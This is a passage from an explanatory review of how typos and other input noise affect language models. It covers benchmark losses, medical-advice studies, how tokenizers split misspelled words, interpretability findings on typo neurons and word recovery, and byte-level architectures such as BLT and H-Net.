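All four models lost between 1.3 and 2.7 points at the lowest typo rate. At the highest, the large models lost about 6 points and the small ones about 19. GPT-5.2's share of wrong answers nearly tripled, from 3.2% to 9.0%, although its loss was small relative to its high score.

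Typos that made questions unanswerable can't fully explain why the small models failed in the last row. GPT-5.2 answered 91.0% of the questions correctly at the highest typo rate, so at most 9.0% were impossible to answer, unless it remembered some from training. LLaMA-3-8B lost 18.8 points, so at least half of its loss came from questions that another model could still answer.

Liu and colleagues also limited each answer to 100 tokens and marked any answer without a readable result as wrong. A model that needed extra steps to interpret a garbled question could reach the limit before giving its result.

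### Instructions that a program checks

Typos had a very different effect on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using a given word or format. A response passes only if it meets every requirement. Liu and colleagues also used two benchmarks in which another language model judges the replies. In MT-Bench, it scores replies in a conversation from 0 to 5, and in AlpacaFarm, it chooses between the tested model's reply and a fixed reference reply. The table shows the relative drop on each benchmark at a typo rate of 0.7.

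| Model | GSM8K | IFEval | MT-Bench | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 33% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 26% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 23% | 14% | 12% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 24% | 33% | 13% | 17% |

Typos barely lowered GPT-5.2's performance on AlpacaFarm, but they cut its pass rate on IFEval from 78.4% to 52.9%, as large a relative drop as LLaMA-3-8B's. Liu and colleagues suggest that typos damage the keywords that IFEval's program checks. Suppose a prompt asks for the word "budget" twice, and a typo turns it into "budgwt". The program still checks for "budget", so a model fails if it copies the typo and passes if it corrects it. A user would want an ordinary word corrected, but copying could be safer for a username or a product code.

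Liu and colleagues did not count how many failures came from damaged keywords. In some prompts, the errors had probably made a requirement unreadable, so no model could have followed it.

The MT-Bench losses in the table are uncertain because the judge may have made the effect of typos look larger than it was. Liu and colleagues had people score a sample of the replies, 24 for each kind of prompt. The judge scored replies to clean prompts 0.37 points higher than people did, and replies to prompts with typos 0.32 points lower. The difference between those biases, 0.69 points, is larger than any of the four models' losses, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.52 points. However, the samples were small and contained different replies.

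### Typos in messages from patients

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied whether the way a patient writes changes the medical advice a model gives. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

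They inserted or replaced letters at 3% of the positions in the text, so about one word in seven had a typo. In other versions they added stray spaces and line breaks, or had a language model add "colorful" wording, so that a patient's message that had said "I've developed a rash" now began with "Oh god". Another model then recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

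To allow for answers that change by chance, Gourabathina and colleagues calculated

excess change = (share of advice that differed between clean and altered messages) − (share that differed between two runs on the clean message).

The table shows the excess, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home. The last column uses only the cases that clinicians labelled.

| Alteration | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
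|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as white space did, but they didn't clearly push it towards less care, since their figure of 1.0 has a margin of error of 2.6. The university's article on the paper, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, says models suggested managing at home 7% to 9% more often for all nine kinds of alteration, but in the paper that range is how often the advice changed in either direction.

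For most alterations to the text, advice about seeing a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly advised women not to go. With extra white space, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home often changed more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to look after themselves.

Two details weaken the evidence about typos in particular. The paper's example of a message with typos includes "pastV feWw days", with capitals where few typists would put them. Gourabathina and colleagues also repeated the test with the models' randomness turned off. They say they assumed the advice would not change for clean messages, and found that it changed in 24% of cases on average after an alteration. But their table also lists 24.0% for clean messages, and 24.8% for typos on the question of managing at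 home. If the table is right, typos raised the rate of changed advice by less than a percentage point.

They also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, some presented as conversations with a simulated patient. Typos reduced accuracy by 6.5% to 7.5%, depending on the format. Putting all the text in lower case reduced it by 6.3% to 7.7%, although that removes very little information. When Hu and colleagues removed both capitals and punctuation from hard science questions, scores fell by only 0.1 points. Typos and lower case are very different changes, so their similar effects on diagnosis may have a cause other than the typos themselves.

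Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, told MIT News that in follow-up work, the models were fragile to changes that did not affect clinicians.

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of model trained on medical text. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about a medical note, though BlueBERT did only the first two. They added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones, or deleted words, each at three levels.

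Each kind of error had 24 combinations of model, task and level. A result counted as stable if the score fell by less than 5% of its original value, and as catastrophic if it fell by more than half.

| Error | Improved | Stable | Fell by 5% to 50% | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Similar-sounding words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

With typos, 15 of the 24 results were stable or better, even though the program changed 20% to 50% of the letters in each word it picked. Deleting words did more harm, presumably because a damaged word still gives some clue to its meaning.

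A higher score doesn't always mean that the model understood the text better. Joshi and colleagues describe an abstract about gallbladder cancer whose official label was "digestive system disease". On the clean version, the model answered "neoplasm" (a tumour), which is a reasonable description of cancer. When typos garbled "carcinoma" and "cancer", it switched to the official label, so its score rose even though the typos had hidden the most important fact in the abstract.

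The two medical studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Joshi and colleagues compared overall scores, which can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse. Gourabathina and colleagues also report that the advice to individual patients changed while overall accuracy on the patients' messages stayed the same.

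## What happens inside a model when a word is misspelled

In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, replacing letters did about ten times as much harm as swapping or doubling them, although the same share of characters changed. So the harm depends on more than the number of wrong letters. It also depends on how the tokenizer splits the misspelled word and how well the model can recover the intended word from the pieces.

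### How one wrong letter changes several tokens

Byte-pair encoding builds up a word in steps, and later steps depend on earlier ones. Suppose a tokenizer has learned only six merges, in this order:

1. o + u → ou
2. y + ou → you
3. n + g → ng
4. you + ng → young
5. n + e → ne
6. ne + g → neg

The tokenizer starts by splitting "young" into five letters. Merges 1 and 2 produce "you", merge 3 produces "ng", and merge 4 joins them into a single token. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "youneg", which has an extra "e". The tokenizer still produces "you", but the "e" separates "n" from "g", so merge 3 can't produce "ng" and merge 4 can't apply. Merges 5 and 6 join the last three letters, and the model receives "you" and "neg". Both tokens also occur in plenty of text unrelated to youth.

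Other typos in the same word give different results with these six merges.

| Text | Edit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| young | none | young |
| youngg | last letter doubled | young, g |
| youneg | letter inserted | you, neg |
| younh | last letter replaced | you, n, h |
| yuong | two letters swapped | y, u, o, ng |

The swap does the most damage because it blocks the first merge, and two later merges depend on that one. Doubling the last letter leaves the original token intact and adds another token after it.

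Real vocabularies are much larger, so the pieces tend to be longer. In *TokSuite*, a comparison of tokenizers by Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "doctor" whole but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", while Llama 3.2's splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". A very common typo such as "teh" may have its own token if the tokenizer learned its vocabulary from unedited web pages.

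A misplaced space can break two words at once. When the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) becomes "güns ayısı", the tokenizer of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, produces four tokens instead of two.

A correctly spelled word can also be represented by different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists sixteen ways that "strawberry" can appear in text, with different capitals and different spaces or punctuation marks in front. GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens for them. A model has to learn from its training text that all these token sequences refer to the same fruit, and this practice may partly explain why it can cope with typos at all.

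### Token survival

Hu and colleagues tested whether the loss of the original tokens predicts the loss of accuracy. For each kind of change, they calculated token survival, the share of the clean question's tokens that remained. If a typo breaks one token in a ten-token question, survival is 90%, however many pieces that token splits into. Adding "um" leaves all ten in place, so survival stays at 100% even though the question is longer.

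Across 18 kinds of change to the text, including typing errors and imitations of speech, survival correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (+0.79), and the share of newly added tokens correlated much more weakly (−0.28). Squaring these correlations shows that survival could account for 62% of the variation in the accuracy change and added tokens for 8%. The table shows some of the 18 kinds.

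| Change to the question | Original tokens kept | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation tool compresses it | 52.1% | −15.3 |
| Half the small words ("of", "the") removed | 94.2% | −0.15 |
| Fillers ("um", "like") added | 94.7% | −2.6 |
| Question moved before the facts | 95.7% | −1.8 |
| Words swapped for ones that sound alike | 99.0% | −0.33 |

The compressed questions are an extreme case, but the correlation rises slightly, to +0.82, without them. Hu and colleagues name two exceptions to the pattern. Fillers lower accuracy even though most of the original tokens survive, perhaps because adding 46% more tokens dilutes the useful ones. Moving the question to the front also lowers accuracy but changes almost no tokens, so the drop must come from the order.

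The middle three rows also show that survival is a poor predictor of loss when most tokens are intact. They differ by less than two percentage points in survival, but their losses range from almost nothing to 2.6 points. The correlation also can't establish that broken tokens cause the harm, because it compares different kinds of change. Eleven of the changes imitate speech, and several of those also rearrange the sentence.

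Token survival doesn't obviously explain the large difference in effect between replacing letters and swapping them. Hu and colleagues extend the same rule from tokens to letters, since swapping and doubling keep all the original letters in the text. But a swap can destroy a word's token just as a replacement does. For example, neither "yuong" nor "younh" contains the token "young". If models handle swaps much better, they must be using the surviving letters in some way, even though they receive text as tokens.

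### The same model with fourteen tokenizers

If broken tokens cause much of the harm, some tokenizers should handle noise better than others. Comparing existing models tests this poorly because they also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, data sources and starting values but different tokenizers.

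They wrote 40 easy sentence-completion questions, such as "The capital of France is". Native speakers translated these into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and made altered versions in each language. The noise category includes typos, wrong keys, scanning errors, and missing letters or spaces. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy for some of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | English noise | Noise in other languages |
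|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 10% | 18% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 11% | 20% |
| ByT5 (reads bytes) | 259 | 14% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 14% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 16% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 16% | 25% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 19% | 25% |
| Average of all 14 | – | 15% | 21% |

A large vocabulary gave no protection. TokenMonster had the smallest drop in English and shared the smallest in other languages, although its vocabulary was built from English text alone. Unlike most tokenizers, it looks ahead in the text and revises its choices. It also uses the same token for "hello" with or without a space in front. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that representing a word with the same tokens more often helps the model.

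The model with the smallest drop can still score lower than another on noisy text. On clean English questions, the TokenMonster model scored 88% and the Gemma 2 one 98%. Applying the drops in the table to those scores leaves about 79% for TokenMonster and 82% for Gemma 2.

The results for individual kinds of noise are also erratic. In English, the Comma model lost 5% from wrong keys and 20% from other typos, while the mBERT model lost 24% and 11%. There were only 40 base questions, so one answer can move a score by 2.5 points, and some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

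Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size. This holds for most of the variations they tested, but they note that noise is an exception. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, English noise caused a drop of 20% for a model with 300 million parameters, 15% for one with a billion and 9% for one with seven billion. This range is about as wide as the range across all 14 tokenizers. The three models received the same broken tokens, so the largest must have made better use of them.

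### Neurons that respond to typos

A model looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the updated vector is called a hidden state. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which uses several parallel units called heads to bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each position separately. The feed-forward network's units are called neurons, and a neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds to the input.

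Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to typos. They gave models a dictionary definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly when there were no typos. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of the definition.

A simple comparison of "young" with "youneg" would have a flaw. The typo also turns one token into two, and a neuron might respond to any word that arrives in pieces. As a control, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens as the typo, for example "y" and "oung". Each neuron's score was

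score = activation on typos − max(activation on clean words, activation on split words),

where each activation is an average over many definitions. Suppose a neuron averages 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean words and 0.8 on split words. It scores only 0.1, because it responds almost as strongly to a split word without a typo. If it averaged 0.3 on split words instead, its score would be 0.6.

Tsuji and colleagues called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". To find out what these neurons do, they set the neurons' outputs to zero and repeated the test on other definitions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the share of correct answers for Gemma 2.

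| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | random | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | typo neurons | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | random | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The typo neurons matter more than random ones. But switching them off in the 2B model lowered the score by 13 points on definitions with typos and by 16 points on clean ones. If the neurons only repaired typos, the clean score would have stayed near 1.00. Tsuji and colleagues infer that the neurons also help to process grammar and word forms in general.

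The Gemma results leave doubt about whether the typo neurons have a special role in handling typos. With all its neurons, the 2B model answered 86% as many definitions correctly with a typo as without. With the typo neurons off, the figure was 87% (0.73/0.84). The model became worse at the whole task, but typos did no more relative damage. Qwen 2.5 provides better evidence of a special role, since three of the four models tested lost 4 or 5 points more on typos than on clean definitions. However, Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, even though it involved some random choices.

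The location of the typo neurons suggests what they do. In Gemma 2, many are in the first fifth of the layers, where earlier research found that models join the pieces of a word. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have more in the last fifth. All the models have many in between, where hidden states combine information from more of the text. When Gemma 2 gave the right answer despite a typo, more of the typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. This suggests that the rest of the definition helps the model identify the misspelled word.

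When the two larger Gemma models failed, however, more of the typo neurons were in the earliest layers. Some of those neurons may be reacting to the typo without repairing it. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish the two cases.

Attention heads showed a similar problem. They generally spread their attention more widely when the text contained a typo. In one example, "processed" was misspelled as "pbrocessed" in the definition "not refined or processed". One head in Gemma 2 9B linked words with related meanings, which could help to repair the typo. The typo seemed to disrupt another head, which normally tracked the ends of sentences. Switching off the 22 heads that reacted most to typos in Gemma 2 27B lowered its clean score to 0.69, but switching off 22 random heads lowered it to 0.35. So the heads that react most to typos are not the ones the model needs most,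 at least in the larger models.

### Rebuilding a word from its letters

Another experiment uses no typos and tests only whether a model can reassemble a split word. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly spelled questions with every letter as a separate token and no marks between words. The models were trained on ordinary tokens, so it was unusual for them to receive "natural" as "n", "a", "t", "u", "r", "a", "l".

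To see whether a model recovered the words, Yang and colleagues compared the hidden state at each letter with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. They listed the five closest matches at each position and checked which of the original tokens appeared anywhere in these lists. For each layer, the recovery score was

recovery = (original tokens found in the lists) / (all the different original tokens).

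If "What is natural gas?" normally has five tokens and the search finds four of them, the score is 80%. The search could find a token at the wrong position by chance, but the main results held when the researchers looked for each token only at the letters that belonged to it.

The next table shows results on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single letters | Highest recovery score |
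|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Gemma recovered nearly all the words, mostly in its early layers, and lost little accuracy. Llama recovered about a quarter of the words early on and most of the rest much later, and it lost more than a third of its accuracy.

High scores alone don't show that a model uses the recovered words. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed them. They treated each token as a direction in the space of hidden states and subtracted whatever part of the hidden state pointed that way. If h is the hidden state and w is the token's direction, with length 1, then

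new h = h − (h · w)w.

In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the new hidden state is (0, 4), which keeps everything in h except the part that identifies the word. The researchers removed that part only at the letters of the word, from a chosen layer to the end of the model.

Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers but hardly changed when it started later, presumably because the model had already used the words. In Llama, removing the small group of words recovered early did far more harm than removing the larger group recovered late. That would explain why Llama gets little benefit from a fairly high recovery score.

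The letters of a word are at different positions, so a model needs attention to combine them. Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters of the same word but left attention to other words intact. Blocking it from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only from later layers onwards had much less effect. Recovery scores also fell when they blocked it in only the first five layers.

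These experiments make a good case that models rebuild words and use them, but the recovery score is a poor way to compare models from different families. Qwen had the lowest score in the table but lost the least accuracy. The contrast between Gemma and Llama also partly reflects size, since the smaller Gemma-2-2B lost 33.7 points. But size doesn't explain everything, since Qwen2.5-3B lost only 6.7 points, while the larger Mistral-7B lost 58.4 and fell to roughly chance. Within a family, models that recovered more words in the early layers lost less accuracy, but Yang and colleagues could not explain the differences between families.

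### Why a misspelled word is harder than a split one

A model that does nearly as well when words are split into single letters won't necessarily handle typos as well. Splitting "from" into "f", "r", "o", "m" keeps all the letters in order, so joining them gives the original word, but a typo changes the string itself. "Fom" could be "from", "form" or "foam" with a letter missing, so the model has to use the context to choose between them. Some typos also produce real words, so the model may have to decide whether there is an error at all. In one of Altıntaş and colleagues' questions, changing "the number of days in a week" to "weak" made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, although both words have their own tokens.

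The single-letter test is harder in another way, because it breaks up every word and removes the spaces, while most typed messages contain only a few typos. It tests whether a model can join the pieces of words, without testing whether it can correct wrong letters.

That correction is harder because a token's identification number doesn't record which letters the token contains. Models learn some spelling from their training text, but *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that they begin to use it reliably only in the middle layers. In three of the four models examined, the improvement came at the layer where attention to the word was highest.

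Rabe and colleagues gave models the spelling of each token directly by combining its usual vector with vectors for its first 16 bytes, adjusted to record each byte's position. With this change, a model with about 800 million parameters counted letters in words correctly 27.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% without it. The change also improved how well models of various sizes predicted ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computing power would. Counting letters is a different task from repairing typos, but both depend on knowing how a token is spelled.

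A model may not treat two ways of splitting a word into tokens as equivalent, even when the word is spelled correctly. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) asked models to replace the bracketed words in a news article and leave the rest unchanged. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, a model returned the same word in different tokens, such as "un", "bel" and "ievable" instead of the usual single token for "unbelievable". Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the model mistook the new tokens for a new word. But the models picked their output tokens partly at random, so a model that failed to replace the word could also have split it unusually by chance.

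If Ayoobi and colleagues are right, their result limits what one can conclude from word recovery. A model could rebuild "unbelievable" well enough to answer a question about it and still fail to identify its own output as the same word.

### Words with scrambled letters

The ability to read words with scrambled inner letters is jokingly called "typoglycemia", a name that came from the false claim about Cambridge research. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) asked why language models can cope with such text even though scrambling makes some words identical. "Form" and "from", for example, have the same first and last letters and the same inner letters.

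In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, 1,372 words become identical in this way, or about 0.12% of the different words in the collection. That percentage understates the problem because the list includes very common words such as "from", "could" and "there". The listed words occur 1,828 times each on average, which makes about 2.5 million occurrences in roughly 100 million words of text, or one word in forty.

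Context usually settles which word is meant. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in about 2.55 million sentences, and BERT chose correctly between the possible originals 96.58% of the time. Common pairs dominate this average, and some of the rarer ones were much harder. BERT chose "form" over "from" in 99.7% of the cases where "form" was right, but it chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39.1% of the cases where "spectre" was right. The rest of each sentence was intact, so the test was easier than reading a text in which every word is scrambled.

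Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small versions of BERT from scratch. The first used ordinary Wikipedia text. For the second, they sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically, so "person" always became "peorsn". For the third, they sorted all the letters. They left words of three letters or fewer unchanged. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks, after different numbers of training steps.

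| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times as much training, the model that read words with sorted inner letters nearly caught up with the ordinary one. The ordinary model didn't get the extra training, so the comparison favours the scrambled text, but it suggests that most of the information needed for these tasks survives when the inner letters lose their order. Sorting all the letters seems to destroy more information, since further training didn't help the model that read those words. On one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, both scrambled models remained well behind the ordinary one.

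These models had an advantage over an ordinary chatbot processing a typo. Sperduti and Moreo point out that a model may treat "peorsn" as an entirely new token, with no direct way to detect that it has the same letters as "person". Their second model encountered that spelling every time the word came up, so it could learn what "peorsn" meant as it would learn any other word. A chatbot trained on countless examples of "person" may never have encountered the particular scramble a user types.

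## Models that read bytes or characters

If broken tokens cause much of the harm from typos, one remedy is to remove the tokenizer. A byte-level model reads the raw bytes of the text, so a typo affects only the bytes of the mistyped characters. Replacing one English letter with another changes one byte, and swapping two neighbouring letters changes two. The extra "e" in "youneg" turned one token into two, but it adds only one byte and leaves the five bytes of "young" in order.

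A byte-level model still has to work out that "youneg" means "young", but it receives the letters. Capitals are harder because every byte of "YOUNG" differs from the matching byte of "young". The model can learn the 26 pairs of uppercase and lowercase letters and apply them to any word, whereas a token-based model has to learn what each capitalized word's tokens mean.

In Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison of 14 tokenizers, the byte-level model was only slightly more robust than average on noisy English. However, it had the same design as the token-based models, while more recent byte-level models have extra parts that combine bytes into larger units.

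### Early models and the problem of length

ByT5, a Google model published in 2022, ran its whole network on every byte. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) say that it was more robust to noise and competed with token-based models on a quarter of the data, but needed a great deal of computing. Two other models shortened the input before most of the processing. CANINE (2022) read characters and merged neighbouring positions, and Charformer (2021) grouped the input into blocks of several sizes at once.

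An English token averages about 4.6 bytes, so a model that processes every byte takes four to five times as many steps to process the same text. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compared models that used the same amount of computing per byte of text. Under this limit, a token-based model could have 760 million parameters, but a plain byte-level model could have only 210 million. The token-based model averaged 53.3% on seven benchmarks of clean text, and the byte-level model 44.1%.

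### The Byte Latent Transformer

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), developed mainly at Meta, groups bytes into "patches". Its largest component runs once per patch instead of once per byte.

A separate small model first reads the text and predicts each byte from the ones before it. The uncertainty of a prediction is its entropy,

H = −sum of p(v) × log₂ p(v) over all 256 byte values v,

where p(v) is the predicted probability of the value v. If two values are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and another 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of answering "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after "M" the rest of "Mozart" is easy.

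A new patch starts wherever the entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is one patch and the rest of the name is another. For their largest model, Pagnoni and colleagues instead started a patch wherever the entropy rose sharply from one byte to the next. The average patch was about 4.5 bytes long, roughly the length of a token, but patches don't have to come from a fixed vocabulary.

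Three components then process the text:

1. The local encoder, a small network, looks up a vector for each byte and uses attention to combine the vectors in each patch into one.
2. The global model, which has most of the parameters, reads the patch vectors and produces a vector for predicting what comes next.
3. The local decoder, another small network, turns that vector into bytes, one at a time.

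BLT's encoder also looks up a vector for every run of three to eight bytes. A letter in the middle of a text belongs to three runs of length three, four of length four and so on, so one wrong letter can change up to 33 of these vectors. The simple argument that a typo changes one or two inputs therefore doesn't quite hold for BLT, although the vectors for the individual correct bytes stay the same.

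A typo probably also makes the letters after it harder to predict. If so, BLT would divide that part of the text into shorter patches and use more computation on it.

### H-Net's learned chunks

Like BLT, Hwang and colleagues' H-Net has a small encoder, a large main network and a small decoder. H-Net learns where to put boundaries while it learns to predict text, whereas BLT relies on a separate model trained beforehand and a threshold that its developers choose.

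Its encoder produces a vector for each byte, and a component called the router compares neighbouring vectors. The boundary score at position t is

p = ½ × (1 − similarity between positions t and t − 1).

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors calculated from the encoder's output. It is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts when p is at least 0.5, which means the similarity is zero or negative. Only the vectors where a chunk starts go on to the main network.

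Training works by making many small adjustments, and a yes-or-no boundary is difficult to learn that way because a small adjustment usually leaves the answer the same. H-Net therefore blends each chunk's output with the one before it:

blended output = P × (this chunk's output) + (1 − P) × (previous blended output),

where P is the boundary score for the chunk. At a score of 1.0 the chunk keeps its own output, and at 0.5 half comes from earlier chunks. The result now changes gradually with the score, so training can improve the boundaries. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, chunk lengths fluctuated severely during training and the model predicted text less well.

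The model could still put a boundary at every byte, which would save no computing, or at almost none, which would discard too much information. To prevent this, the training adds a penalty,

penalty = N/(N − 1) × ((N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)),

where N is the target number of bytes per chunk, F is the share of positions with a boundary and G is the average boundary score. With a target of six, the penalty is 1 when F and G are both one sixth. It rises to 6 if every byte is a boundary and to 1.2 if none is.

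The penalty guides the chunk length but doesn't set it exactly. The larger one-stage H-Net had a target of six bytes per chunk but averaged 4.7. It put most boundaries at spaces, and it often still split the text between words when the researchers deleted some of the spaces. In a two-stage H-Net, the main network is itself an H-Net, which can group words into phrases such as "the backbone". Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) object in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* that developers have to tune the target by hand. They instead raise it from 5 to 6.5 during training.

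### Five kinds of noise on HellaSwag

HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model reads the start of a short passage and picks the most plausible of four endings. Pagnoni and colleagues made noisy versions of it by adding noise to the passage, the endings or both, and averaged the results. Later work on byte-level models has reused these versions.

| Noise | What the program does | "tomorrow" becomes |
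|---|---|---|
| Spaced capitals ("AntSpeak") | Capitalizes every letter and puts spaces between them | T O M O R R O W |
| Dropped letters | Deletes 10% of the characters | tomorow |
| Random case | Capitalizes half of the characters | tOMorRoW |
| Repeats | Repeats 20% of the characters up to four times | tommmorroow |
| Upper case | Capitalizes everything | TOMORROW |

"Byte Latent Transformer: Patches Scale Better Than Tokens" compares BLT with a token-based model of Llama 3's design. Both had 8 billion parameters and the same training data. The last column gives results for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on about 16 times as much text.

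| HellaSwag accuracy, % | Llama 3 design | BLT | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Spaced capitals | 45.6 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Dropped letters | 53.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Random case | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| Repeats | 57.0 | 66.6 | 61.5 |
| Upper case | 72.9 | 77.3 | 76.5 |
| Average of the five noisy tests | 56.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 |

BLT averages 8 points higher than the token-based model trained on the same data. The paper prints BLT's average as 64.3, but BLT's five scores average 65.1, which also fits the 8-point advantage that Pagnoni and colleagues report in their text. Llama 3.1 either matched BLT or came within a point of it, depending on which average is used. Training on far more text therefore improved robustness on this test almost as much as reading bytes did.

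BLT's advantage over a comparable token-based model was only 4.4 points on text with dropped letters, but it was far larger on tasks about the letters themselves. On CUTE, a benchmark of such tasks, BLT spelled words out correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the token-based model. A model can evidently fail to spell a word on request and still recognize it with a letter missing.

Hwang and colleagues ran the same five tests on smaller models, which they had trained only on clean text. The next table covers their larger models, which have 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters.

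| HellaSwag accuracy, % | Token-based | One-stage H-Net | Two-stage H-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Spaced capitals | 31.6 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Dropped letters | 30.7 | 32.7 | 34.7 |
| Random case | 28.0 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| Repeats | 28.5 | 31.2 | 33.0 |
| Upper case | 43.0 | 58.4 | 61.7 |
| Average of the five noisy tests | 32.3 | 38.6 | 40.9 |
| Robustness score | 22.2 | 39.5 | 42.8 |

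The robustness score in the last row is meant to show how much of a model's ability survives the noise. Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so the formula subtracts 0.25 from both accuracies:

robustness score = 100 × (perturbed accuracy − 0.25) / max(unperturbed accuracy − 0.25, 0).

By this measure, the token-based model kept about 22% of its ability under noise, or 100 × (0.323 − 0.25)/(0.58 − 0.25), while the one-stage H-Net kept about 40%.

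### How much the noise tests prove

Results vary widely across the five tests that make up the average. Upper case and random case account for 87% of the one-stage H-Net's advantage over the token-based model. On the other three tests, its average lead is only 1.3 points, and it scored slightly below the token-based model on spaced capitals. BLT's advantage is more evenly spread, and the two case tests account for 36% of it.

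It is useful for a model to handle capitals, since people leave caps lock on, but misspellings are harder to fix before the model reads them. A program can convert capitals to lower case, though this loses some information about names and abbreviations.

None of the five tests closely resembles ordinary typing. Few people put a space after every letter or capitalize half their letters at random. The test that drops letters comes closest to typos, but it deletes a tenth of all characters, so about 41% of five-letter words lose at least one letter (1 − 0.9⁵). That is well past the point where accuracy began to fall in Hu and colleagues' tests. The suite also omits swapped letters and replaced letters, and replaced letters were the most harmful kind of error in Hu and colleagues' tests.

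The small models' scores are also close to chance. With spaced capitals, dropped letters and repeated letters, every model in the H-Net table scored between 28% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. When all the models have lost most of their ability, their scores give little evidence of which would handle a few typos better.

A model can get a higher robustness score by doing worse on clean text. Among the smaller models that Hwang and colleagues trained, a plain byte-level model averaged 30.7% under noise and the token-based model 30.9%, but their robustness scores were 36.9 and 20.2. The byte-level model scored much higher because its accuracy started lower on clean text, at 40.5% against 54.5%, and so fell less under noise.

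H-Net's learned boundaries don't seem to be the main source of its robustness either. A version that started a new chunk at spaces and similar characters averaged 39.8% on the noisy tests, slightly more than the one-stage model with learned boundaries.

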